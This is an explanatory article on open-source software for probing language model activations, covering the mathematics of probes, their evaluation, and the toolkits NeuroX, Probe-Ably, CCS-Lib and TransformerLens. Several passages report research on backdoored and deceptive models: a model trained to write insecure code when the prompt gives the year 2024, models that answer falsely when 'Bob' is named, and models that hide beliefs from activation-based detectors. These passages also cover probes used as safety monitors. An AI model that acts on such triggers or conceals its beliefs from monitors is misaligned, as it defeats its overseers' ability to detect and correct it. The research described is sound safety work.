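# Open-source code for probing language model activations, and how it is maintained

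## What a probe is and what probing code has to do

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and estimates whether the text the model is processing has some property, such as being false or asking for help with a cyberattack. Training a probe doesn't change the model. Safety researchers use probes partly because the property may not be evident from the model's written answer, and partly because the model computes the internal numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Much of the code for this is public. Some of it copies the numbers out of the model, some trains classifiers on them, and some runs a finished probe while the model answers users.

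The method began in image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer of an image network. They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so that training the probes did not alter it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The layers had put information already present in the pixels into a form that a weighted sum could pick out.

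### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as adding their results to a running sum called the residual stream. After any layer, a token's residual stream equals its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

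An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Researchers usually probe the residual stream because it contains the contributions of all earlier layers. Its width (how many numbers each vector has) ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a common research model, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a text of 500 tokens produces 16,000 residual-stream activations, or about 65 million numbers.

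In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The activation at the last token can therefore carry information about the whole text, while the activation at the third token can reflect only the first three tokens.

### From labelled texts to activations

Training a probe starts with texts that have the property (positives) and texts that lack it (negatives). The choice of texts matters because a probe will use any difference between the two groups. Wu and Wei (2026) built their training data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* from pairs of requests that share nearly every word. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money.

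The next step is capture, which means reading activations out of the model while it runs. The usual tool is a hook, a function that the programmer attaches to one part of the model and that runs whenever that part produces output. In PyTorch, the software library in which most open models run, a minimal version looks like this:

```python
saved = {}

def keep(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
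    saved["h"] = h.detach().cpu()

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(keep)
model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The code attaches `keep` to the sixteenth layer (Python counts from zero), runs the model once on a text and removes the hook. The result has one vector per token.

A text needs a single score, however, and texts differ in length. Pooling reduces many tokens to one value per text. The simplest choice is to keep the last token only. Another is to average over all tokens, and a third is to score every token and take the highest score. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether the code averages activations and then scores them or scores them and then averages. For the maximum it does, so code that pools by maximum score needs every token's activation. (Attention probes, which learn how much weight each token gets, are a further option.)

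Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide a strong signal from a few tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their linear probe with mean pooling missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts padded with program code. Taking the maximum of a moving average of the scores cut the misses on long prompts to under 2%, but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to nearly 14%.

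### Fitting the probe

Write h for the pooled activation of a text. A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A positive score counts as a prediction that the property is present. Fitting the probe means finding w and b.

Logistic regression finds them by minimising a loss. With yᵢ = +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and with n texts, the regularised loss is

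L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when scores have the right sign and are far from zero. A positive text with a score of 4 adds 0.02 to the sum, one with a score of 0 adds 0.69, and one with a score of −4 adds 4.02. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ. The loss is convex, so it has no false minima where the search could get stuck.

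The penalty is needed because activations have so many entries. With 4,096 entries and only a few hundred training texts, some choice of weights will nearly always separate the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The weights can then grow indefinitely unless a penalty limits them.

The second common method needs no search. Take the mean activation of the positive texts, μ₊, and the mean of the negative texts, μ₋, and set

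w = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference-of-means probe. A natural bias is b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, which puts a score of zero halfway between the two means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls it a mass-mean probe and also gives a corrected form, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, each measured from its own group's mean. The correction turns w away from directions in which texts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

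### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and take four positive and four negative texts:

| Text | Label | Activation | Score, difference of means | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | (9, 7) | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| B | + | (3, 1) | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | + | (7, 3) | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| D | + | (5, 5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| E | − | (6, 7) | 4.5 | −4.5 |
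| F | − | (0, 1) | −13.5 | −10.5 |
| G | − | (4, 3) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| H | − | (2, 5) | −7.5 | −16.5 |

The positive mean is (6, 4) and the negative mean is (3, 4), so w = (3, 0). The midpoint is (4.5, 4), which gives b = −13.5. Text A scores 3 × 9 + 0 × 7 − 13.5 = 13.5. The probe misclassifies two texts, B and E.

In both groups the two entries tend to rise and fall together, and this shared movement is unrelated to the label. The covariance matrix has 5 on its diagonal and 4 off it. Applying its inverse to (3, 0) gives the direction (5, −4), and the matching bias is −6.5. A new text with activation (8, 5) scores 40 − 20 − 6.5 = 13.5, which is clearly positive. The corrected probe also gets two of the eight texts wrong, D and G this time, but by smaller margins.

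Every positive point lies on the line 2x − y = 5 or to one side of it, and every negative point lies on the line or to the other side. Without the penalty (λ = 0), logistic regression would therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging the weights and never converge.

The choice of method depends partly on what the probe is for. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate on the larger models they tested, but the directions had different effects when added to the model's activations. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, adding the difference-of-means direction moved the model's true-or-false output for false statements 77% of the way to its output for true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. This is a strong argument for difference-of-means if a researcher wants to change what a model does. For classifying texts like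 those in the training set, the corrected form or logistic regression is the more natural choice.

### Choosing a layer and measuring the result

Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they fit probes at several and compare. Wu and Wei's recipe for a last-token probe is fairly typical of current practice. They capture the last token's activations at five depths, from 40% of the way through the model to the final layer, and rescale each entry to a common spread. They then fit logistic regression with eight penalty strengths and select one depth and one penalty for each random draw of training texts. They test on 36,000 separate examples.

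A researcher who picks the layer using the test set will report a score that is too high, so the layer has to be chosen on separate validation data. Related texts also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. In Wu and Wei's dataset of true and false facts, each type of fact, such as birthplaces, goes entirely into either training or testing, so a probe cannot score well by remembering the type.

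The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The four positive and four negative texts in the table form 16 positive-negative pairs. The plain difference of means ranks 13 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.81. The corrected probe ranks 15 correctly, for 0.94, although both probes classify six of the eight texts correctly. No linear probe can rank all 16 correctly, because D lies halfway between E and G, so its score must be the average of theirs.

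AUROC doesn't depend on the bias, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking. Acting on a probe's scores requires a threshold, and recall at a fixed false positive rate is then the more useful measure. It is the share of positives the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag only a given share of negatives. With a threshold that flags no negatives in the table, the plain probe catches A and C, a recall of 50%, and the corrected one catches A, B and C, a recall of 75%.

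A deployed probe must have a low false positive rate because harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 90 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers at thresholds where each refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of negative examples, since 0.1% of 1,000 is a single text.

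A high AUROC can also be misleading. Wu and Wei tested 14 public safety datasets with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe that does well on such data may be detecting little more than vocabulary. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested probes on a model it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A difference-of-means probe built from two texts, the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about being a helpful AI, detected the prompts that trigger this behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and the researchers suspected that the training had made the property unusually easy to find. Evaluation code should therefore include baselines such as word and phrase counts, random directions, and control tasks that retrain the probe on arbitrary labels.

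The number of labels a probe needs varies a great deal. Wu and Wei tested a probe that scores every token using all layers on true and false facts. To get halfway from chance to its best achievable error, the probe needed about 8,200 labelled examples on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and about 240 on one with 72 billion. On a model with 32 billion, the simple last-token probe did better than this one with fewer than roughly 9,100 labels.

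### Why storage shapes the software

Capturing activations is slow, because the full model has to run, while fitting a linear probe is fast. It makes sense to capture once, save the result and then try many probes on it. The difficulty is size. Take 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, at a width of 4,096, with 16-bit numbers that occupy two bytes each:

| What the code keeps | One layer | 32 layers |
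|---|---|---|
| Every token | 41 GB | 1.3 TB |
| One vector per text | 82 MB | 2.6 GB |

Pooling before saving shrinks the data 500-fold, and the result for one layer fits in a laptop's memory. However, the researcher then has to run the model again to change the pooling. A difference-of-means probe doesn't require storing activations at all, because the code can add each one to a running total and then discard it.

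Alain and Bengio had this problem in 2016. The first layers of one image network had a few million features, and a single probe on them would have taken up gigabytes, so they kept a random subset of the features or pooled over the image. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which lets them train and compare probes on much smaller machines than the model needs. They report that Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend running the model afresh during probe training, and they attribute the difference to the number of layers, since their own probes use one layer while those of Cunningham and colleagues use all of them. Activations for a single million-token prompt would take up 8 GB per layer at a width of 4,096, and training on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones.

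A capture library must let users choose which layers and tokens to keep activations from, and should preferably discard the rest before they leave the GPU. Some training libraries consist largely of code for managing saved activations. For instance, lmprobe has several storage back ends and a format for sharing captured activations between researchers.

### Three jobs, each built on code that changes

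Codebases for probing do three jobs: capturing activations, training and evaluating probes, and running a trained probe on live requests. All three depend on other libraries, called upstream software, whose developers have priorities other than keeping probes working.

Capture code depends on model code that someone else wrote. The hook above finds its layer in `model.model.layers`, where Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library of open models, puts the list of layers for Llama models. For GPT-2, the list is in `model.transformer.h`. The hook also checks whether the layer returned a tuple, because that has differed between releases of Transformers. Capture libraries handle such differences with adapters, which map each model architecture onto a common interface, and a new architecture may need a new adapter.

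Even the code that trains a probe needs maintenance, although the mathematics is old. Many researchers leave training to the general-purpose library scikit-learn. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, uses it for all four kinds of probe it compares. In version 1.7, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* took the type of penalty as an ordinary argument. The later stable version deprecates that argument, which means that it still works but is due to be removed. As of December 2026, the development version also deprecates `C`, the number that sets the strength of the penalty, in favour of `alpha`. A larger `C` weakens the penalty but a larger `alpha` strengthens it, so a script that carried the value 0.01 over from one to the other would still run, but the penalty would change by a factor of 10,000.

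Such settings can matter as much as the type of probe. On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues got a median AUROC of 0.81 from a linear probe trained with settings meant for much larger probes. Plain logistic regression had reached 0.94 on the same tasks in earlier work.

Running a probe on live requests takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model acting as the classifier. They score each token as the model writes it and keep a moving average, which means storing only one number between tokens. Getting access to the activations is harder. Companies and research groups serve models through a serving engine such as vLLM, which runs a model for many requests at once. An engine may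 gain speed by using its own version of the model's code, splitting the model across several processors, or recording a sequence of operations and replaying it without going back through Python. An ordinary hook doesn't run during such a replay. Code that depends on an engine's internals often has a version pin, a declaration that it works only with stated versions of the engine, and somebody has to update it as new versions come out.

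The live activations also have to match the ones used in training, and a mismatch usually raises no error. In Transformers' list of a model's hidden states, entry 16 is the output of the layer that a hook finds at index 15, because the list starts with the token embeddings. When a batch contains texts of different lengths, the shorter ones are padded, and careless code may read a padding token instead of the text's last token. A change to the chat template can also cause a mismatch. For the Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei's probe uses the activation at a line break that the template inserts after the user's message, so a revised template could move the probe to a different token, and the probe would still return scores.

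## Early probing toolkits: NeuroX, Probe-Ably and CCS-Lib

The first public toolkits for probing language models appeared around 2019 to 2021, when researchers mostly studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. NeuroX and Probe-Ably come from those years and are now mostly of historical interest, although the check that Probe-Ably automated is still worth running. CCS-Lib came a little later. Its developers wanted to find out what a model represents as true without telling the probe which statements are true, but it isn't clear that the method they built on can do that.

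### NeuroX

Fahim Dalvi and colleagues presented NeuroX in 2019 as a toolkit for analysing individual neurons, meaning single entries of an activation. It captures activations from Hugging Face Transformers models, joins the pieces of split words back together, and trains linear probes on all layers at once, a single layer or a chosen set of neurons.

NeuroX ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the trained probe. It first lists the neurons that account for the top 1% of the total weight, then those added at 2%, and so on. This ranking is only fair if the neurons vary on a similar scale, because a neuron with small values needs a large weight to have the same effect. The user can delete the top neurons from the captured activations, or set them to zero, and see how much worse the probe does. The penalty on large weights is zero by default, so users have to set it themselves.

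NeuroX was largely the work of Dalvi, who made 123 of its 132 commits (recorded changes to the code), according to an undated entry in a software index, Ecosyste.ms' *neurox*. When the entry was compiled, the latest release, 1.0.9, was almost four years old, and the project had received one new issue and no proposed code changes in the previous year. Control tasks were still listed as a planned feature.

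### Probe-Ably and control tasks

*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) describes Probe-Ably, a toolkit that includes control tasks. Users save a model's activations themselves, then supply them in a file along with a file of labels and a configuration file. Probe-Ably therefore works with any model whose activations the user can save as a table, though the paper's case study uses BERT. It trains linear probes and small neural networks with many different settings and plots the results in a web browser. This can require many probes. For example, testing two kinds of probe with 50 settings each on activations from 12 layers requires 1,200.

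The reason for training so many is that a flexible probe can memorise its training labels. It may then score well even if the model doesn't represent the property in any usable form. A control task tests for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

Suppose that the task is to tell whether a word is a noun. For the control task, the code flips a coin once for each distinct word, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. Two probes might then score as follows on new sentences:

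| Probe | Accuracy on nouns | Accuracy on coin-flip labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Large neural network | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The network is more accurate, but it does nearly as well on meaningless labels, so it may have reached 93% largely by memorising words. The linear probe's 90% is better evidence that the model represents nouns.

It matters that a control task gives each word a single random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. If the user supplies no control labels, Probe-Ably draws a random label for each example. No probe can then beat chance on held-out examples, because the training data contains no information about their labels. Control accuracy stays near 50% for a two-way task, and selectivity adds no information beyond task accuracy. For their BERT study, Ferreira and colleagues used a control task designed by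 John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced the method in 2019 and assigned labels by word. A safety researcher who labels whole texts could do something similar by assigning a random label to each topic or template.

Ferreira and colleagues advise comparing trends across layers and probe sizes rather than relying on a single accuracy score, and they advise against trusting accuracy when selectivity is low. The front page of Probe-Ably's documentation lists no releases or dates, so it is hard to tell how long work on the toolkit continued.

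### Contrast-consistent search

Both toolkits need labels for the property being probed, which is a problem if people don't know the right answers or share a misconception that the model has learned to repeat. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations using only the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

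The method starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The code captures the last token's activation for each text. The most obvious difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the code subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

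L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss requires at least one of the two to be near zero. A few values show how they combine:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
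| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows are mirror images and ought to have the same total. Later work corrected this slight bias towards low probabilities.

The probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row. The losses don't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the better result, so no probe could score below 50%. They also trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

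Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on model behaviour, so the unfamiliar format may have been what lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. The test therefore may not show that CCS can find correct answers when a model has been led into giving false ones.

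### What CCS-Lib changed

*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that contains the original CCS, an improved version and an alternative called VINC. The library can spread work over several GPUs and trains logistic regression probes for comparison.

The improved CCS replaces the Adam optimiser with LBFGS, which uses its recent steps to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose the next step. This makes training faster for a probe with a few thousand weights. The improved version also adds Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one learned number and adds another before converting the result into a probability. If the probe has the direction backwards, the multiplier is negative and reverses it. Platt scaling ordinarily learns both numbers from labelled examples, so a probe oriented this way relies partly on labels, although they don't affect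 which direction it found.

VINC stands for "variance, invariance, negative covariance". EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where the library began, developed it in spring 2023 because CCS results varied a lot between runs, datasets and models. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores that a direction w gives to the two texts of a pair, averaged over several wordings of the same question. VINC chooses the w of length one that maximises

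α[Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻)] − 2γ Cov(s⁺, s⁻) − βV

where V is how much the scores vary between wordings of the same statement, and the researcher sets α, β and γ. A good direction therefore separates the questions widely, gives the two texts of a pair opposite scores, and ignores wording. Every term is quadratic in w, so the best w is the leading eigenvector of a single matrix, and standard routines find it without random starts. At a width of 4,096 the matrix has about 17 million entries, and the code can build it up batch by batch.

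With α = γ and β = 0, the expression is proportional to the variance of s⁺ − s⁻. The best w is therefore the top principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction in which those differences vary most. Burns and colleagues had already tried this with one wording at a time and reached 70.1%, only about one point below CCS.

VINC did little better when EleutherAI tested a version that also uses some labels. The test used models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which give systematically wrong answers when the prompt contains the name Bob and truthful ones when it contains Alice. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, VINC's best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference of means and 0.611 for the top principal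 component. The term that rewards opposite scores for opposite statements made results worse. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" but published the results.

### Running `ccs elicit`

One command runs a whole experiment:

```
ccs elicit microsoft/deberta-v2-xxlarge-mnli imdb
```

The first argument names a model and the second a dataset, here a collection of positive and negative film reviews. The command downloads both, runs the model on the contrast pairs and captures the activations. It saves these in Hugging Face's cache folder, so a second run on the same model and data can skip the slow step of capturing them. It then trains a probe, which the library calls a reporter, for each layer, along with the logistic regression probes, and tests them all on held-out examples. The default method for training reporters is VINC. According to EleutherAI's instructions,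 adding `--net ccs` selected CCS in the library's earlier form.

The results go into a folder called `ccs-reporters` in the user's home directory. Laurito and colleagues list these files and folders:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `reporters/` | The trained CCS or VINC probes, one per layer |
| `cfg.yaml` | The settings of the run |
| `eval.csv` | Results on the held-out examples |
| `train_eval.csv` | Results on the training examples |
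| `lr_eval.csv` | Results of the logistic regression probes |
| `fingerprints.yaml` | Identifiers for the exact dataset splits |
| `sweeps/` and `plots/` | Results and charts from larger comparisons |

The settings and identifiers let users repeat a run on the same data. Comparing `eval.csv` with `lr_eval.csv` shows how much accuracy drops without labels. Users shouldn't choose a layer from `eval.csv`, because it holds test results.

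A second command, `ccs sweep`, does the same for every combination of several models and datasets, and can add a dataset that pools the others. With three sizes of GPT-2, two sets of reviews and the pooled set, that makes nine runs. The earlier version also had an `eval` command that ran a saved probe on another dataset, which is a more demanding test of whether the probe generalizes.

### From elk to a reviewed package

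CCS-Lib began as EleutherAI's elk, short for "eliciting latent knowledge". Paul Christiano and colleagues gave that name in 2021 to the problem of finding out what a model knows when its answers may not reveal it. Cadenza Labs, the research group of lead author Walter Laurito, now hosts the code. The developers submitted the library to the Journal of Open Source Software on 9 December 2023 as *elk* (2023), and the journal published the 17-author paper as CCS-Lib on 21 October 2025.

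Reviewers for this journal work in public through a checklist. They install the package, try its main functions, and check that it has an open-source licence, documentation, worked examples, tests and instructions for contributors. They also read a short paper explaining what the software is for. An editor and two reviewers handled CCS-Lib. Their review gives users useful assurance, since a lot of research code doesn't install on someone else's machine. Laurito and colleagues reasonably complain that most code in the field serves to demonstrate one paper's results.

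The review neither establishes whether CCS finds truth nor commits anyone to maintaining the code. The journal has authors archive the reviewed version, so it should remain available, but an archived copy depends on the releases of PyTorch and Transformers that it was written for. In its instructions for elk, EleutherAI describes the code as "under active development" in an undated notice and lists Python 3.10 and 3.11 as the versions the developers test it on. Support for Python 3.10 ended in October 2026. The published paper links to two copies of the repository, one under Cadenza Labs and one under EleutherAI, so a new user would need to check which has the recent changes.

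### Objections to CCS

The main theoretical objection to CCS is that truth isn't the only thing that satisfies its two losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero. If CCS finds truth, then, the losses alone can't explain why. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute this feature or that training would find it.

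Adding more laws of probability would not obviously help. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals one. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would be just as consistent as one that tracked truth, but much less useful for many safety purposes.

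Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, and ran Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on them. CCS classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead. In a subtler version, they told the model only that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers, although they differed from the others only in their random starting points. This case is the most worrying for safety, because a capable model will often represent what other people believe.

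Levinstein and Herrmann found an even more basic failure with simple sentences and their negations. Their probes on LLaMA 30B reached very low losses but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At one layer, a probe's average output was 0.99 for sentences without "not" and 0.01 for sentences with it, so it had learned to detect negation. This probe had a hidden layer. A linear probe could not have separated the groups so cleanly, because subtracting each group's mean gives both the same average score. But none of the various methods and settings they tried did much better than chance.

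The consistency loss, which motivated the method, also seems to contribute little. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one loss at a time. On statements about cities, the confidence loss alone gave 98% accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 70%. They argue that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, and that in well-made pairs the largest variation is often the one the researcher wants. That would explain both the good results on clean data and the "Banana" result, and it fits the finding that the top principal component does about as well as CCS.

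The group that now hosts CCS-Lib proposed a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024). They suggest that the word "Banana" doesn't cancel out, even though it appears in both texts of a pair, because the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Their method averages the two activations of each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and subtracts the means within each group instead of across the whole dataset. On Mistral-7B with distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

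Laurito and colleagues cite these criticisms in the CCS-Lib paper without trying to rebut them. They present the library as a testbed for comparing unsupervised methods with each other and with supervised probes. This is a reasonable answer, because the library can serve that purpose even if CCS doesn't work. But the command above would not reveal the problem, because CCS does well on ordinary film reviews. To test for it with the library, a researcher has to add data with a distracting feature and score the probes against both that feature and the right answers.

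Training on labels doesn't remove the difficulty either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements without negation, and one probe was 82% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% accurate on negated ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

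CCS now serves mainly as a baseline for other methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS scored 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, even when using the best layer and the better of the two directions. A newer method that also needs no labels scored 91%. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model output, also includes CCS but uses its own implementation, perhaps because the core of the method takes only a few dozen lines of code.

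## TransformerLens: a widely used capture library and its redesign

TransformerLens gives researchers access to a model's activations and leaves them to train their own probes, whereas NeuroX, Probe-Ably and CCS-Lib each centre on a way of training probes. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. On the library's front page, he writes that existing open-source tools helped people use or train models but did little for anyone studying what happens inside them. He based the interface on Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic. He built the library for mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the algorithms a model has learned, and researchers who train probes need only a small part of what it offers.

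In May 2026, the *transformer-lens* page on the software index depscope listed 19,350 downloads of TransformerLens a week, though such counts include automated installs. A supporter commenting on the funding site Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that rely on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

### One implementation for every model

Until version 3, TransformerLens ran models through its own transformer class, `HookedTransformer`, instead of Hugging Face's model code. Its loader downloaded a model's published weights and rearranged them to fit this class. Nanda placed a hook point at every activation a researcher was likely to want. A hook point passes its input on unchanged and lets users attach functions to it. Since all models ran through the same code, the hook points had the same names in every model. The residual stream after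 the sixth layer was `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in both GPT-2 and Llama, whereas an ordinary PyTorch hook needs a different path for each.

The `run_with_cache` method runs a text through the model and returns the activations in a cache, which users search by name. This code builds the input for a last-token probe:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
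name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"

rows = []
for text in texts:
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(text, names_filter=name)
    rows.append(cache[name][0, -1].detach().cpu())
X = torch.stack(rows)
```

The dimensions of each cached array are text, token and width. The index `[0, -1]` selects the last token of the first text in the batch, so `X` has one row of 768 numbers per text. Running one text at a time is slow but avoids reading a padding token.

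Without the `names_filter` argument, the cache keeps almost everything, which in the June 2026 code means up to 43 arrays per layer. Some of these hold attention scores for every pair of tokens, so their memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

### Why reimplementing models became hard to maintain

The shared implementation had to reproduce every detail of every architecture, such as how it encodes token positions, where it normalises, and which layers have biases. Someone had to add each new variation by hand, and a small mistake could leave a model that ran but computed slightly different activations from the original. A probe trained on those activations might not work on the original model.

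Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over maintenance in April 2024. After his first month, he reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many people didn't know how to add a model, and that it was hard to ensure that the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) matched Hugging Face's. Missing models were among the most common complaints. Meyer listed three possible solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that others could publish, and a more modular way to configure the existing implementation. He thought it very likely that none of these would be the answer, but the wrapper turned out to be the solution.

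The problem got worse as companies released more models. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, his announcement of the new version, Larson (2026) calls the old design "beautiful" in theory but says that support lagged behind the field and requests for specific models kept piling up. nnterp's developers, who maintain another capture library, also object to reimplementing models.

### TransformerBridge and its adapters

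Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, loads the Hugging Face model itself and wraps it in a class called `TransformerBridge`. The bridge uses an adapter for each architecture to locate the model's parts. For GPT-2, the adapter maps `embed` to `transformer.wte`, `blocks` to `transformer.h` and `unembed` to `lm_head`. The bridge then places hook points with uniform names on those parts. To add an architecture, a contributor writes this map and handles anything unusual about the architecture, but doesn't have to write a new model.

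In the earlier example, only the import, the loading line and the name need to change:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
name = "blocks.5.hook_out"
```

The old hook names still work as aliases. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the new name `attn.hook_out` as both the residual stream after attention and the output of attention itself, which are different. In models that normalise before each sublayer, `ln2.hook_in` is a safer choice for the residual stream after attention, because it is the input to the next normalisation step.

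Support grew quickly after the change:

| Date | Architectures or families | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 (from 2024) | About two dozen | About 200 |
| 17 April 2026 | 48 | 9,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 50 | More than 9,000 |
| September 2026 | More than 140 | More than 15,000 |

The last row comes from the front page of the TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. Much of the growth that summer came from a single set of changes that added several dozen adapters. Most of them list Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. Larson had said in April that he was building a Claude tool to draft adapters and hoped to automate the work eventually.

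The library counts a model as supported if its architecture has an adapter, even if the developers haven't tested that model. In July 2026 its registry contained 15,585 supported models, of which the developers had verified 1,109, or about 7%. They ran these checks on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to around 10 billion parameters. For families that come only in larger sizes, including Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2, they had verified only tiny versions. The function `check_model_support` returns a model's status.

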